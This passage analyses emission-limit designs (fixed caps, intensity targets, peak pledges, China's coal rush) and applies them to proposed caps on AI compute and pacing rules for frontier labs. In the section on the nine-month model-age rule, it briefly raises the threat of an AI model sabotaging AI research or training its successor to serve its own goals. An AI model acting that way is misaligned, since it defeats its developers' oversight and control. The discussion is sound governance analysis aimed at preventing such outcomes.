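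The intensity target works well here because Germany's emissions and GDP move together in the model. Where they don't, tying the limit to GDP can make the required effort harder to predict. Sue Wing, Ellerman and Song (2006), in *Absolute vs. Intensity Limits for CO2 Emission Control*, derived how closely the two must move together.

Let E be business-as-usual emissions in the target year and Y be GDP. Neither is known in advance. They have means Ē and Ȳ, standard deviations σ(E) and σ(Y), and a correlation ρ. The government plans to permit a share s of expected emissions, so s is 0.9 for a 10 percent cut.

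- Under a fixed cap, the effort is E − sĒ. Only E is uncertain, so the variance of the effort is σ(E)².
- Under an intensity target, the permitted ratio is k = sĒ/Ȳ and the effort is E − kY. Its variance is σ(E)² + k²σ(Y)² − 2kρσ(E)σ(Y).

The intensity target gives the smaller variance when k²σ(Y)² is less than 2kρσ(E)σ(Y), which means that ρ must exceed kσ(Y)/2σ(E). Now substitute for k and write CV for the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The condition becomes:

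ρ > s × CV(Y) / (2 × CV(E))

An intensity target raises the allowance when GDP is above forecast. That helps if emissions are also above forecast, but otherwise it only adds noise. The formula contains a 2 because the adjustment can overshoot. Newell and Pizer (2008) explain in *Indexed Regulation* that an adjustment twice the right size misses by as much as no adjustment.

If GDP and emissions are equally hard to forecast and the target is close to business as usual, the correlation between them has to exceed about 0.5. A stricter target lowers this threshold, because a smaller allowance changes by fewer tonnes for the same error in the GDP forecast.

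The relevant correlation is between forecast errors in emissions and forecast errors in GDP. Emissions and GDP both rise over time in most growing economies, so the raw figures look closely related even where the forecast errors are not. Newell and Pizer estimated the correlation between these errors for 19 high-emitting countries and got values from 0.01 to 0.74.

They also calculated CV(Y)/(ρ × CV(E)) for each country. An intensity target passes the test if this number, multiplied by s, is below 2. For a 10 percent cut, s is 0.9. China's number is 1.4, and 0.9 × 1.4 is 1.26, so China passes. Japan's number is 4.0, and 0.9 × 4.0 is 3.6, so Japan fails. It would pass only if it planned to cut emissions by more than half. At a 10 percent cut, nine of the 19 countries pass, including the United States, and ten fail, including India, France and the United Kingdom.

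Sue Wing and colleagues tested their condition on historical data and found that intensity targets did reliably better than fixed caps in developing countries, with mixed results in rich ones. India is an exception on Newell and Pizer's figures, which is a reason not to rely on that pattern. In *Revisiting the Case for Intensity Targets*, Marschinski and Edenhofer (2010) suggest more specific reasons why emissions and GDP may be weakly correlated: a large farming sector, a mostly nuclear grid, or a run of cold winters.

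Marschinski and Edenhofer also tested fixed caps and intensity targets using real forecasts. They took the US Energy Information Administration's 1999 projections for 2010 and supposed that countries had adopted them as targets intended to require no cuts. The agency had underestimated both China's emissions and its GDP by about 30 percent. A fixed cap would have forced China into an unplanned cut of 2.1 billion tonnes, while an intensity target would have come within 1 percent of the intended result. For India, the agency had overestimated emissions by 4 percent and underestimated GDP by 21 percent. A fixed cap would have left India 49 million tonnes of slack, while an intensity target would have left 433 million tonnes, almost a third of the country's emissions.

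Even an intensity target that passes the test brings only a modest gain. At best it shrinks the uncertainty to √(1 − ρ²) of its former size, so a correlation of 0.6 removes a fifth of the uncertainty and a correlation of 0.75 removes a third. If the true correlation is near zero, the target can double the variance of the effort.

### Weighing the two forms

Marschinski and Edenhofer conclude that fixed caps are the safer choice. Caps are simpler, and governments can soften them by letting emitters save unused permits for later or borrow from future years, which evens out the effort without estimating a correlation. In their model, a cap also gave a stronger incentive to lower carbon intensity, so they doubt the common claim that intensity targets do more to encourage clean technology.

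Ellerman and Sue Wing are more sympathetic to ratios, mainly because a country signing an agreement fears for its economic position decades ahead, the one thing it cannot negotiate over. An intensity target adjusts to that position automatically. It also keeps the burden divided roughly as the parties first agreed, while fixed caps shift the burden toward whichever economy grows faster than expected. But Ellerman and Sue Wing concede that no form of limit will produce an agreement among countries unwilling to make real cuts.

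The disagreement is partly about what the limit is for. If a government has already decided to limit its emissions, the statistical case for a ratio is weak in about half the countries Newell and Pizer examined. But a ratio may be worth having even where its statistical benefit is small if fear of unexpectedly fast growth keeps a country from signing.

A compromise is to tie only part of the limit to GDP:

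permitted total = (1 − η) × fixed cap + η × k × GDP

The limit is a fixed cap at η = 0 and an intensity target at η = 1. Sue Wing and colleagues show that with the right η, the effort is at least as predictable as under a fixed cap. The best value is ρ × CV(E)/(s × CV(Y)), which is 1 divided by the number in the test above. On Newell and Pizer's figures, a 10 percent cut would call for an η of about 0.8 in China and 0.3 in Japan. Newell and Pizer found few if any governments that had tried this. A government that wanted to would first have to estimate the correlation ρ.

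In *The Case for Intensity Targets*, Pizer supports ratios for economies with a long upward trend but advises against adjusting the limit every year, because short-term swings in emissions do not consistently follow the economy.

Predictable costs come first in all these comparisons, which makes sense for carbon dioxide. It accumulates over decades, so an extra tonne does about the same damage whether a country's emissions that year are high or low. Ellerman and Sue Wing note that economic theory favors a fixed limit where damage rises steeply with the quantity. Nobody knows how risk rises with AI compute. If it rises gradually, a floating total is tolerable. But if developers could build systems they cannot control once compute passes some scale, keeping the total below that scale matters far more than keeping the cost predictable.

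### Which denominator could work for compute

The economists above wrote about emissions. The following analysis extends their reasoning to compute and is not a published finding. A useful denominator should move with business-as-usual compute, be hard for the limited party to inflate, and have some relation to risk. None of the four obvious candidates meets all three criteria.

| Denominator | Moves with compute? | Can the limited party inflate it? | Related to risk? |
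|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Far too little | Hardly, except on paper | No |
| National electricity use | Far too little | Yes, at a cost | No |
| Spending on AI safety | Loosely | Easily, by relabeling | Yes, if the money is well spent |
| The other side's compute | Probably closely | No, but the other side can misreport it | To the gap, not the total |

**GDP** grows too slowly to be a useful denominator. If a country copied China's carbon target and promised to cut its compute per unit of GDP by 17 percent in five years, its compute could grow by only 1 to 6 percent in that time, assuming GDP grew by 4 to 5 percent a year. On current trends compute would grow about 100-fold or more, so the target would amount to a freeze. A workable target would have to let the ratio rise, but it would then in effect cap the growth rate of compute while still requiring GDP statistics. For example, if the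 ratio could rise tenfold over five years, total compute could grow 12.2-fold with GDP growth of 4 percent a year and 12.8-fold with growth of 5 percent.

The formal test is misleading here. Suppose that business-as-usual compute is equally likely to grow 2.5-fold or 3.3-fold a year. Over five years it would grow 98-fold or 391-fold, a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.60. If GDP is equally likely to grow by 4 or 5 percent a year, its CV over the same period is only 0.024. For a limit at half of expected compute, the correlation between compute and GDP has to exceed 0.5 × 0.024/(2 × 0.60), or 0.01, so almost any positive correlation passes. Yet even with a perfect correlation, tying the limit to GDP would make the effort needed to meet it only 2 percent less uncertain, because GDP varies so much less than compute.

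A country is unlikely to inflate its GDP to get more compute. Sue Wing and colleagues consider it implausible that governments would seek faster growth just to escape an emissions limit, though China's revised intensity figures show that new accounting can change the measured ratio. A compute allowance tied to GDP could still grow as a result of compute use if AI raised GDP. Marschinski and Edenhofer found a similar loop in emissions trading. When a country with an intensity target buys permits from a country with a fixed cap, its output grows, its allowance grows with it, and the two countries together emit more than before.

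A limit on compute per kilowatt-hour of national electricity use would favor China. China used more than 10 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to Dialogue Earth, over twice as much as the United States. Under the same limit, it could therefore have more than twice as much compute as the United States, which now has about seven times as much as China. American negotiators would be unlikely to agree to that. A country could also raise its allowance by building power stations and aluminum smelters, which would not make AI safer. Data centers' electricity use follows compute much more closely, but a limit based on it would in effect restrict the efficiency of chips. A country could double its compute by doubling its data centers' power supply, but would breach the limit if it switched to more efficient chips.

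**Spending on safety** is an attractive denominator because developers would have to do more safety research to expand their compute. Sue Wing and colleagues describe an old objection that intensity limits on individual firms act as a subsidy for whatever is in the denominator. A factory that may emit a fixed amount per ton of steel, for example, has a reason to make more steel. This is a defect in a pollution rule, but a limit on compute per dollar of safety spending would be meant to subsidize safety research.

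A rule that ties compute spending to safety spending would measure how much a developer spends on safety, not what that spending achieves. Suppose the rule allows ten dollars of compute for every dollar of safety work, and a developer spends $20 billion on compute and $1 billion on safety. It could comply by spending another $1 billion on safety or by halving its compute spending. It could also comply by moving $1 billion of ordinary engineering into the safety budget, since much of the work of making models reliable would fit either category. Such a ratio might serve as a condition on individual companies, with auditors to check the accounts, but it wouldn't cap compute for a company or state that can afford both.

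**The other side's compute** is the only candidate likely to pass the statistical test by a useful margin. American and Chinese developers respond to the same advances in chips and algorithms and to similar demand. If their compute were equally hard to forecast, with a correlation of 0.8, tying a limit to the other side's compute and setting it at half of expected compute would make the required effort about a third less uncertain than under a fixed cap. The correlation is an assumption, because export controls weaken the link between the two countries' compute and the fast growth is too recent to provide a long record. An American license condition already sets a precedent by tying the quantity of chips shipped to China to the quantity shipped domestically.

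A ratio limit restricts how much compute countries have relative to each other, but not the total. If China may have half as much compute as the United States, both can grow a thousandfold and still comply. Limiting each country to a multiple of the other's compute does not cap the total either. If the United States may have at most seven times China's compute and China at most a seventh of America's, any total is allowed as long as the ratio is exactly seven to one. If the American multiple were five and China's limit stayed the same, no total above zero would satisfy both rules. The leader could also shrink its rival's allowance by hiding some of its own chips.

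Negotiators could avoid these problems by tying the trailing power's limit to the compute the leader is permitted to have, rather than the compute it actually builds. Suppose the United States started from 13 million H100e and could grow by 0.2 OOM (a factor of 1.58) a year, reaching 130 million after five years. If China were allowed half as much by then, its limit would be 65 million, and it could roughly double its compute every year from a starting point of about 1.9 million. Both limits would be growth-rate caps known in advance, and neither would depend on GDP or on what the other side reported.

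## Choosing which compute to limit and how fast it may grow

Negotiators who want a growth-rate cap on AI compute have to decide what to count. The cap could apply to the largest training run, to all the AI chips a country has in operation, to the chips it adds each year, or to the electricity its data centers use. A country can stay within a limit on one of these while the others grow, so the choice matters as much as the rate. Most published proposals limit training runs, but the balance between the United States and China depends more on installed compute.

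### What to count

Training compute is the quantity most closely tied to the danger that most proposals aim to prevent, since models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed treaty proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models above some amount of training compute. The threshold is a first filter for models that need closer examination. A limit on training also costs the economy less than a limit on chips, because companies can keep selling access to the models they already have.

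Inspectors cannot tell from outside whether chips are training a model or serving customers. It also takes few chips to cross a low threshold. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 1,000 of them would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, and 100 would complete it in about five months.

Training compute also becomes a worse guide to capability as methods change. Scholefield and colleagues note that the link between the two is an observed pattern rather than a scientific law, and that researchers disagree about which operations to count. Some would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data. Others would add later refinement, or even the compute a model uses to answer questions. The choice matters because a model that works through a problem at length can beat a larger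 one that answers at once. Other measures have problems too. The number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) tends to rise with training compute but is harder to monitor, and nobody has a standard way to measure the quality of training data.

A cap on installed compute would cover training, research and everyday use together. Covering all three matters if AI systems take over more of AI research, because a developer with more chips could run more copies of a model to do that research. Inspectors would only need to find and count the chips, not learn what each one is doing. But the cap would treat a chip that serves hospitals the same as one that trains the next frontier model, and it would not limit how many chips one developer controls.

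National totals can therefore be a poor guide to the size of the largest projects. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI forecasts, describes a scenario in which China has 15 percent of the world's AI compute and puts two-thirds of it into a single national project. That project would have 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American project would have 15 to 20 percent. The United States would have several times as much compute as China, but its largest project would have at most twice as much as China's. More recent estimates put China's share nearer 10 percent, but concentrating it would have the same effect.

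A cap on installed compute also needs a definition of an AI chip, since enough gaming hardware could be used to train models. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that, under this plan, if production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments might have to make manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, bring them under a cap with tradable permits, or do both.

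Yearly additions are easier to count than chips already in use, because so few factories make them, but a limit on additions slows the stock's growth more gradually. Suppose the world stock has grown 3.3-fold in a year to 20 million H100e, a gain of about 14 million. If no chips retired and additions stayed at 14 million a year, the stock would grow by 70 percent in the first year but by only 18 percent in the fifth, when it would reach 90 million. If additions could instead grow by 0.2 OOM a year, the stock would reach about 360 million after five years, 18 times its starting level. A cap of 0.2 OOM a year on the stock itself would allow only a tenfold rise. A limit on additions also favors whoever already has the most chips, because it doesn't restrict existing ones.

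Data-center power is the easiest quantity to estimate from a distance, but a limit on it would allow more compute each year as chips become more efficient. According to *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023), the amount of computing done per joule has doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000, a trend known as Koomey's law. At that pace, compute could grow almost fourfold in five years with no increase in power, and letting power rise by 21 percent a year would allow compute to grow by 0.2 OOM a year. AI chips may improve at a different pace, so a power limit would limit compute only roughly. It would also favor the country with the most efficient chips, which is the United States for as long as China cannot buy the newest ones.

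A limit on the power each site uses would be even weaker. Pilz and colleagues expect that companies short of power may split a single training run across several locations, so a power limit would have to cover the national total.

Installed compute looks like the best starting point for an agreement between two countries. Even a treaty that limits only training runs needs a count of chips, because inspectors have to know where a run could happen. The same count can support a limit on total installed compute without monitoring what the chips do. Negotiators could then add a limit on training runs if they were willing to accept closer inspection.

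### Fixed thresholds for training runs

The best-known treaty drafts set absolute caps on training compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have countries ban any AI system above 10²⁴ FLOP, whether civilian or military. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits and risk assessments. Member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review both thresholds, which Miotti expects to fall as better algorithms make dangerous systems possible with less compute. An international agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and superhuman AI safely.

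Miotti's draft bans possessing and using systems as well as developing them. Nardo estimates 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so even running that model would have been illegal under the draft. The draft also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do much of their training on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. On a literal reading, those operations would not count toward the limit.

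The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let companies keep using the AI they already have. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A coalition led by the United States and China would find existing chips, track new ones and check how they are used.

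Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Several good models were only a little above it, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 500 times the permitted amount. Better algorithms would keep making permitted models more capable, so MIRI's compute cap depends on a second, much more intrusive part of the draft, which restricts research that leads toward superintelligence.

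Other proposals and laws set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues list treaty proposals that start regulating at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The legal thresholds can be higher because developers who cross them face extra duties rather than a ban.

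A low fixed threshold would put the United States and China on nearly equal terms in training, because each already has far more chips than a 10²⁴ FLOP run needs. The United States could still run more models than China, and it would have more chips in reserve for larger training runs if the agreement collapsed.

### A ceiling that rises by 0.2 OOM a year

Nardo proposed a ceiling that rises over time instead. Humanity would keep the growth of its training runs below 0.2 OOM a year until 2050, starting from 10²⁴ FLOP on 1 January 2022. In year Y, the largest permitted run would be:

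10^(24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022)) FLOP

The ceiling would be about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026, 10²⁵ in 2027 and 10²⁶ in 2032. It would rise by a factor of 100 every decade and reach about 4 × 10²⁹ in 2050.

Nardo took the idea from the Paris Agreement's goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C. In Nardo's view, that goal gave governments a clear, measurable aim they could share while disagreeing about policy, and AI needs something similar. Nardo therefore attached no particular policy or justification to the figure of 0.2 OOM a year. The comparison works better politically than quantitatively, because the 2°C goal sets a maximum for an outcome, whereas Nardo's figure is a growth rate for an input and sets no final maximum before 2050.

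Nardo suggested measuring the runs by an "effective training footprint". It starts with all the operations used to train a model, including those used to train any earlier model it builds on. If a base model took 10²⁴ FLOP and another developer refines it with 10²³, the refined model has a footprint of 1.1 × 10²⁴. When a major new algorithm cuts the compute needed for a given performance by some factor, Nardo multiplies the footprint of models that use it by the same factor, so an algorithm that halves the compute needed doubles the footprint.

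This correction for algorithms could matter more than the growth rate. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold every year. With the correction, physical compute in the largest run would have to shrink by 47 percent a year to stay under the ceiling. Without it, physical compute could rise 1.58-fold a year, and effective compute would rise about 4.8-fold, almost as fast as physical training compute has grown since 2020. But inspectors cannot count algorithmic progress as they count chips. Governments would have to agree on performance tests and on how much of a gain came from algorithms, and either side could dispute the answer.

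### Limits on pace and capability

Some proposals would slow AI development without limiting the amount of compute. The most prominent comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.

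Under this speed limit, developers would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that developers could use the model for safety work in the meantime. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version voluntarily and put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027.

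A waiting period slows development most when development is fast. If a company finished a much more capable model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for half the time before its successor arrived. If the interval shrank to three months, each successor would arrive just as the wait for the previous model ended, so the company would always be doing its research with a model one generation old. But a waiting period doesn't limit the size of the models a company can train, and it doesn't slow progress that comes from more chips rather than from AI models doing research.

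The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests a longer delay: only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The rule would lengthen the period in which AI speeds up its own development and delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to serve the model's own goals. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may also be open to the rule, because they would expect it to change little. Auditors would have to look at how a company used its models and decide what counts as AI research, which is harder than counting chips.

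The same paper proposes a limit based on shares of compute. Each frontier company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results and code it mostly publishes. At most 5 percent would be left for making models more capable. The publication rule makes auditing simpler, since a company that passed off capabilities research as safety work would be giving its competitors the results.

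A limit on the share of a company's compute that may go to a given use works like an intensity target, with the company's total compute as the denominator. Suppose a company devotes half its compute to capabilities research and has to cut that to 5 percent. If its total compute grows 2.5-fold a year, after two and a half years the permitted 5 percent will be as much compute as the original half. The rule would cause a sharp but temporary drop in the compute used for capabilities research, unless the regulator kept lowering the permitted share or also capped the total.

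Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on compute. According to Diario TI, regulators would block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though his essay proposes no values for those thresholds. Hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would base its thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better), but it also gives no values.

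Unlike a limit on chips, a limit on capability accounts for better algorithms. But the regulator must depend on tests inside the company, some of which it can run only after at least part of the training is complete. Between countries, a capability limit would work much like an absolute cap. The leading country would reach the threshold first and have to stop or prove its safeguards, while the trailing country could continue until it reached the same level.

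| Proposal | Form | What it limits | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Absolute cap | Training compute | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ |
| Scher and colleagues | Absolute cap | Training compute | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, approval above 10²² |
| Nardo | Growth-rate cap | Effective training compute | 0.2 OOM a year from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 |
| AI Futures Project | Ratio | Each company's use of its compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety |
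| AI Futures Project | Minimum age | Models that assist AI research | 9 months |
| Amodei | Waiting period | New models that assist AI research | 60 to 90 days |
| OpenAI | Capability limit | Perplexity and other test results | None given |

### How fast the limit may rise

If compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, it reaches 10 times its starting level after five years. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent training runs, it would pass that mark after about 17 months and reach 3,125 times its starting level in five years. Most of the argument about a growth-rate cap concerns rates between these two, and the starting level matters as much as the growth rate.

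Nardo's target is now much stricter than its rate suggests, because it starts in 2022. Nardo calculated that the ceiling would not have allowed GPT-4 until March 2029, six years after its release. The same formula would not allow a run of Grok 4's size until the middle of 2035, ten years after xAI released the model. A government that adopted the target today would in effect ban new frontier training runs for almost nine years.

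Nardo deliberately chose a date in the past, because if the starting level were the largest run on the day of signing, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to delay the talks. With training compute growing fivefold a year and the ceiling rising 1.58-fold, each year of delay would raise every later ceiling by a factor of about 3.2. But under an old baseline, a government whose companies had trained a GPT-4 before the agreement could go on using it, while a government without one would have to wait until 2029 to train its own. A baseline a few months before the talks begin would remove most of the incentive to stall while outlawing fewer existing models.

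One reply to Nardo's target is that the limit should rise at least as fast as hardware improves. If chips get faster and cheaper while the permitted training run barely grows, more and more people can afford a run far above the limit. A company or state that broke the agreement could then leap ahead of everyone who had kept it. Researchers call this unused potential a compute overhang. The opposing view is that some overhang is acceptable, because catching a cheater may still be easier than making superintelligence safe in a few years.

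Whether 0.2 OOM a year, a factor of 1.58, satisfies this condition depends on how hardware progress is measured. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years, or grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, which is well below Nardo's 1.58. But in data from Pilz and colleagues, chips in the leading AI supercomputers improved by a factor of about 1.6 a year, practically the same as Nardo's rate. At that pace, a developer could use its full allowance with the same number of chips every year if it kept replacing them with the newest.

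The number of chips is also rising, so the overhang would grow even if the limit rose as fast as individual chips improved. If installed compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and the largest permitted run grows 1.58-fold, installed compute will grow about tenfold relative to that run in five years. The AI Futures Project calls compute that an agreement keeps out of capabilities work "dry tinder", because it could fuel very rapid progress if the agreement broke down. This is a serious weakness in any limit on training runs alone, because the longer the limit works, the more a country can gain by leaving.

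A cap on installed compute moves the overhang from data centers to factories, where turning it into working AI takes longer. But a cap rising by 0.2 OOM a year would sharply limit growth from the start. A world stock of 20 million H100e could gain only 11.7 million in the first year, about half of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce in 2026. A more gradual cap would start near the current 2.5-fold growth and lower the rate each year, which would give chipmakers time to adjust but allow a higher total.

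### A leader and a follower under the same cap

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower. If the agreement allows the leader to multiply its compute by *a* each year and the follower by *b*, the ratio after *t* years is *R* × (*a*/*b*)ᵗ. Under equal caps, *a* and *b* are the same, so the ratio stays at *R* if both sides use their full allowance, but the absolute gap grows as fast as compute does. If the leader starts with 8 units and the follower with 1, and both grow by 0.2 OOM a year, they have 80 and 10 units after five years, so the gap grows from 7 units to 70.

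Under unequal caps, the follower draws level when R × (a/b)ᵗ equals 1, which gives:

t = ln(R) / ln(b/a)

Suppose the leader has 8 times the follower's compute, and the leader's compute may grow by a factor of 1.5 a year and the follower's by a factor of 2. If both grow at their limits, the follower catches up in ln(8)/ln(2/1.5) = 2.079/0.288, or about 7.2 years.

| Year | Equal caps (factor 1.58): leader | Follower | Gap | Unequal caps (1.5 and 2): leader | Follower | Gap |
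|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 1 | 12.7 | 1.6 | 11.1 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 31.8 | 4.0 | 27.9 | 27 | 8 | 19 |
| 5 | 80 | 10 | 70 | 60.8 | 32 | 28.8 |
| 7 | 201 | 25 | 176 | 136.7 | 128 | 8.7 |

Even with the faster allowance, the follower falls further behind in absolute terms for more than five years before the gap starts to close. By the end of the fifth year, the gap is four times its starting size. A government that cared more about the number of chips than the ratio would have to accept a long period in which the agreement seemed to work against it.

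The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, with a plausible range of four to ten times. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses ten. The table gives the years to parity for several pairs of caps.

| Leader's yearly factor | Follower's yearly factor | From 4:1 | From 7:1 | From 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
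| 1.58 | 2 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
| 1.58 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| 1 (no growth) | 1.58 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 5.0 |

Two pairs of caps can produce parity at about the same time but very different totals, so the choice between them matters a great deal to anyone worried about the total amount of compute. If the leader starts with seven times as much compute, the follower catches up in a little over four years whether the leader grows by a factor of 1.58 a year and the follower by 2.5, or the leader stops growing and the follower grows by 1.58. If the United States leads with 13 million H100e, each side would have more than 90 million at parity in the first case and 13 million in the second.

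Under equal caps of 0.2 OOM a year, the American stock would rise from 13 million to 130 million H100e in five years and the Chinese stock from 1.9 million to 19 million. The gap would grow from about 11 million to 111 million. China could object that the agreement would make permanent a disadvantage that American export controls had helped to create.

The United States could object to equal caps for the opposite reason, that only its own companies would have to slow down. Huawei's expected output of 880,000 H100e in 2026 would increase China's stock by about 46 percent. Without imports, smuggled chips or much output from other Chinese makers, China's growth would stay below the permitted 58 percent, and the cap would not restrain it.

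Unequal caps would meet stronger resistance in Washington because they set a date for the end of the American lead. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China's government, which could use powerful AI to repress people and change the military balance. Amodei wants to combine domestic speed limits with controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centers. Scher and colleagues support a joint halt but list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks.

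American negotiators could also argue that the largest project in each country matters more than the national total, and that China would catch up sooner by that measure. If the leading American project had only 1.5 to 2 times the compute of a single Chinese national project, and the American project grew by a factor of 1.5 a year while the Chinese one doubled, the gap would close in 1.4 to 2.4 years. A separate limit on the largest project in each country would address this objection, but inspectors would need to know who controls each cluster.

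The American lead in capability is also shorter than the lead in chips. The AI Futures Project puts it at four to eight months, and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because part of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Diario TI reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are sometimes 6 to 12 months ahead. With a lead that short, a two- or three-month wait for each new American model would be a large concession unless Chinese developers had to wait too.

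Negotiators could aim for an agreed ratio instead of full parity. To bring the ratio from R down to a target S in t years, the follower's yearly factor has to be:

b = a × (R/S)^(1/t)

If China is to have half as much compute as the United States after five years, b is about 2.04, and China would have to add roughly 2 million H100e in the first year. Huawei's expected output would cover less than half of that, and the rest would have to come from other Chinese factories or from abroad. China probably would not value a larger allowance it could not fill, so such an agreement would probably have to settle how many chips the United States let China buy.

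## Setting a peak date

Negotiators who cannot agree on a growth rate for each year could instead set a single date after which compute must stop growing, as China's peak pledge does for emissions. A peak date places no limit on growth before it arrives, which suits a country that is still catching up but can also encourage a last rush of growth. AI compute grows so fast that even a short rush or delay would make the peak much higher.

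### What a date leaves open

Suppose countries A and B each emit 100 units a year and pledge that their emissions will peak within ten years. A's emissions rise by 1 percent a year for ten years, to about 110, and then fall by 3 percent a year. B's rise by 3 percent a year for ten years, to about 134, and then stay there. Both countries keep the pledge, but over the twenty years B emits about 27 percent more than A.

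A peak pledge needs to define "peak", and China's does not, as Myllyvirta (2025) points out in *Five key climate questions for China's next 'five-year plan'*. The word could mean that emissions have fallen by some amount before the deadline, that they have levelled off, or only that policies exist to restrain them. In 2021 Xi promised that China would gradually reduce its coal consumption between 2026 and 2030. According to Myllyvirta (2026), in *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use*, the energy plans published in 2026 say only that coal consumption will "enter a plateau" in those years. Coal use could therefore rise for three years, dip slightly and finish the period higher than it started.

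China's 2035 target adds a reason to emit more before the peak, because China will measure the promised cut of 7 to 10 percent from that peak. If Beijing applied the same formula to each province, a province that held its emissions at 100 units would have to get down to 90 to make a 10 percent cut. If it first let them rise to about 111, it could make the same cut by going back to 100.

Myllyvirta explains that provinces and industries may raise their emissions early to lock in a higher baseline, a tactic whose Chinese name translates as "storming the peak", and that people have warned about it since Xi announced the current target in 2020. China's answer is dual control of carbon, which adds limits on total emissions to the intensity targets. At the end of 2025, however, Beijing was planning to build that system during the 2026–2030 period rather than have it running from the start. Provinces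 that expected strict limits later therefore had a motive and an opportunity to emit more first. The pass-or-fail assessments introduced in April 2026 reduced that opportunity, but provinces still draft their own limits.

### Coal plants before the 2030 deadline

Coal-fired power plants are the best evidence of a rush. China's leaders promised at the start of the decade to "strictly control" new plants, but then began to promote them. CREA's *Coal is losing ground but not letting go* reports that the authorities approved an average of two projects a week in 2022 and 2023. Proposals for new or revived plants fell in 2024, according to Fortune (2025), although China still accounted for 93 percent of the world's construction starts that year. Patel's *'Rush' for new coal in China hits record high in 2025* (2026) reports that proposals reached a record in 2025.

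| Coal power in China (gigawatts) | Proposed or revived | Permitted | Construction started or restarted | Entered operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023, each year | More than 100 | More than 100 | – | – |
| 2024 | 69 | – | – | – |
| First half of 2025 | 75 | 25 | 46 | – |
| All of 2025 | 161 | – | – | Most in a decade |
| First half of 2026 | – | – | 25 | 30 |

In early 2025, China began or resumed construction on 46 gigawatts of coal plants, equal to South Korea's entire coal fleet. In the first half of 2026, it retired less than 3 gigawatts and had another 204 gigawatts under construction.

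CREA suspects that the industry was making a "last ditch effort" to expand before the 2030 deadline, and its *Built to peak* also describes the record proposals of 2025 as a rush. That is plausible, but developers had other reasons to build. The government wanted coal plants as insurance against power shortages, and it pays their owners for being available, however much electricity they generate. The surge in permits began seven or eight years before the deadline, which fits a worry about shortages better than a rush to beat the deadline. The wave of proposals in 2025 is easier to link to the deadline, though nobody has separated the two motives.

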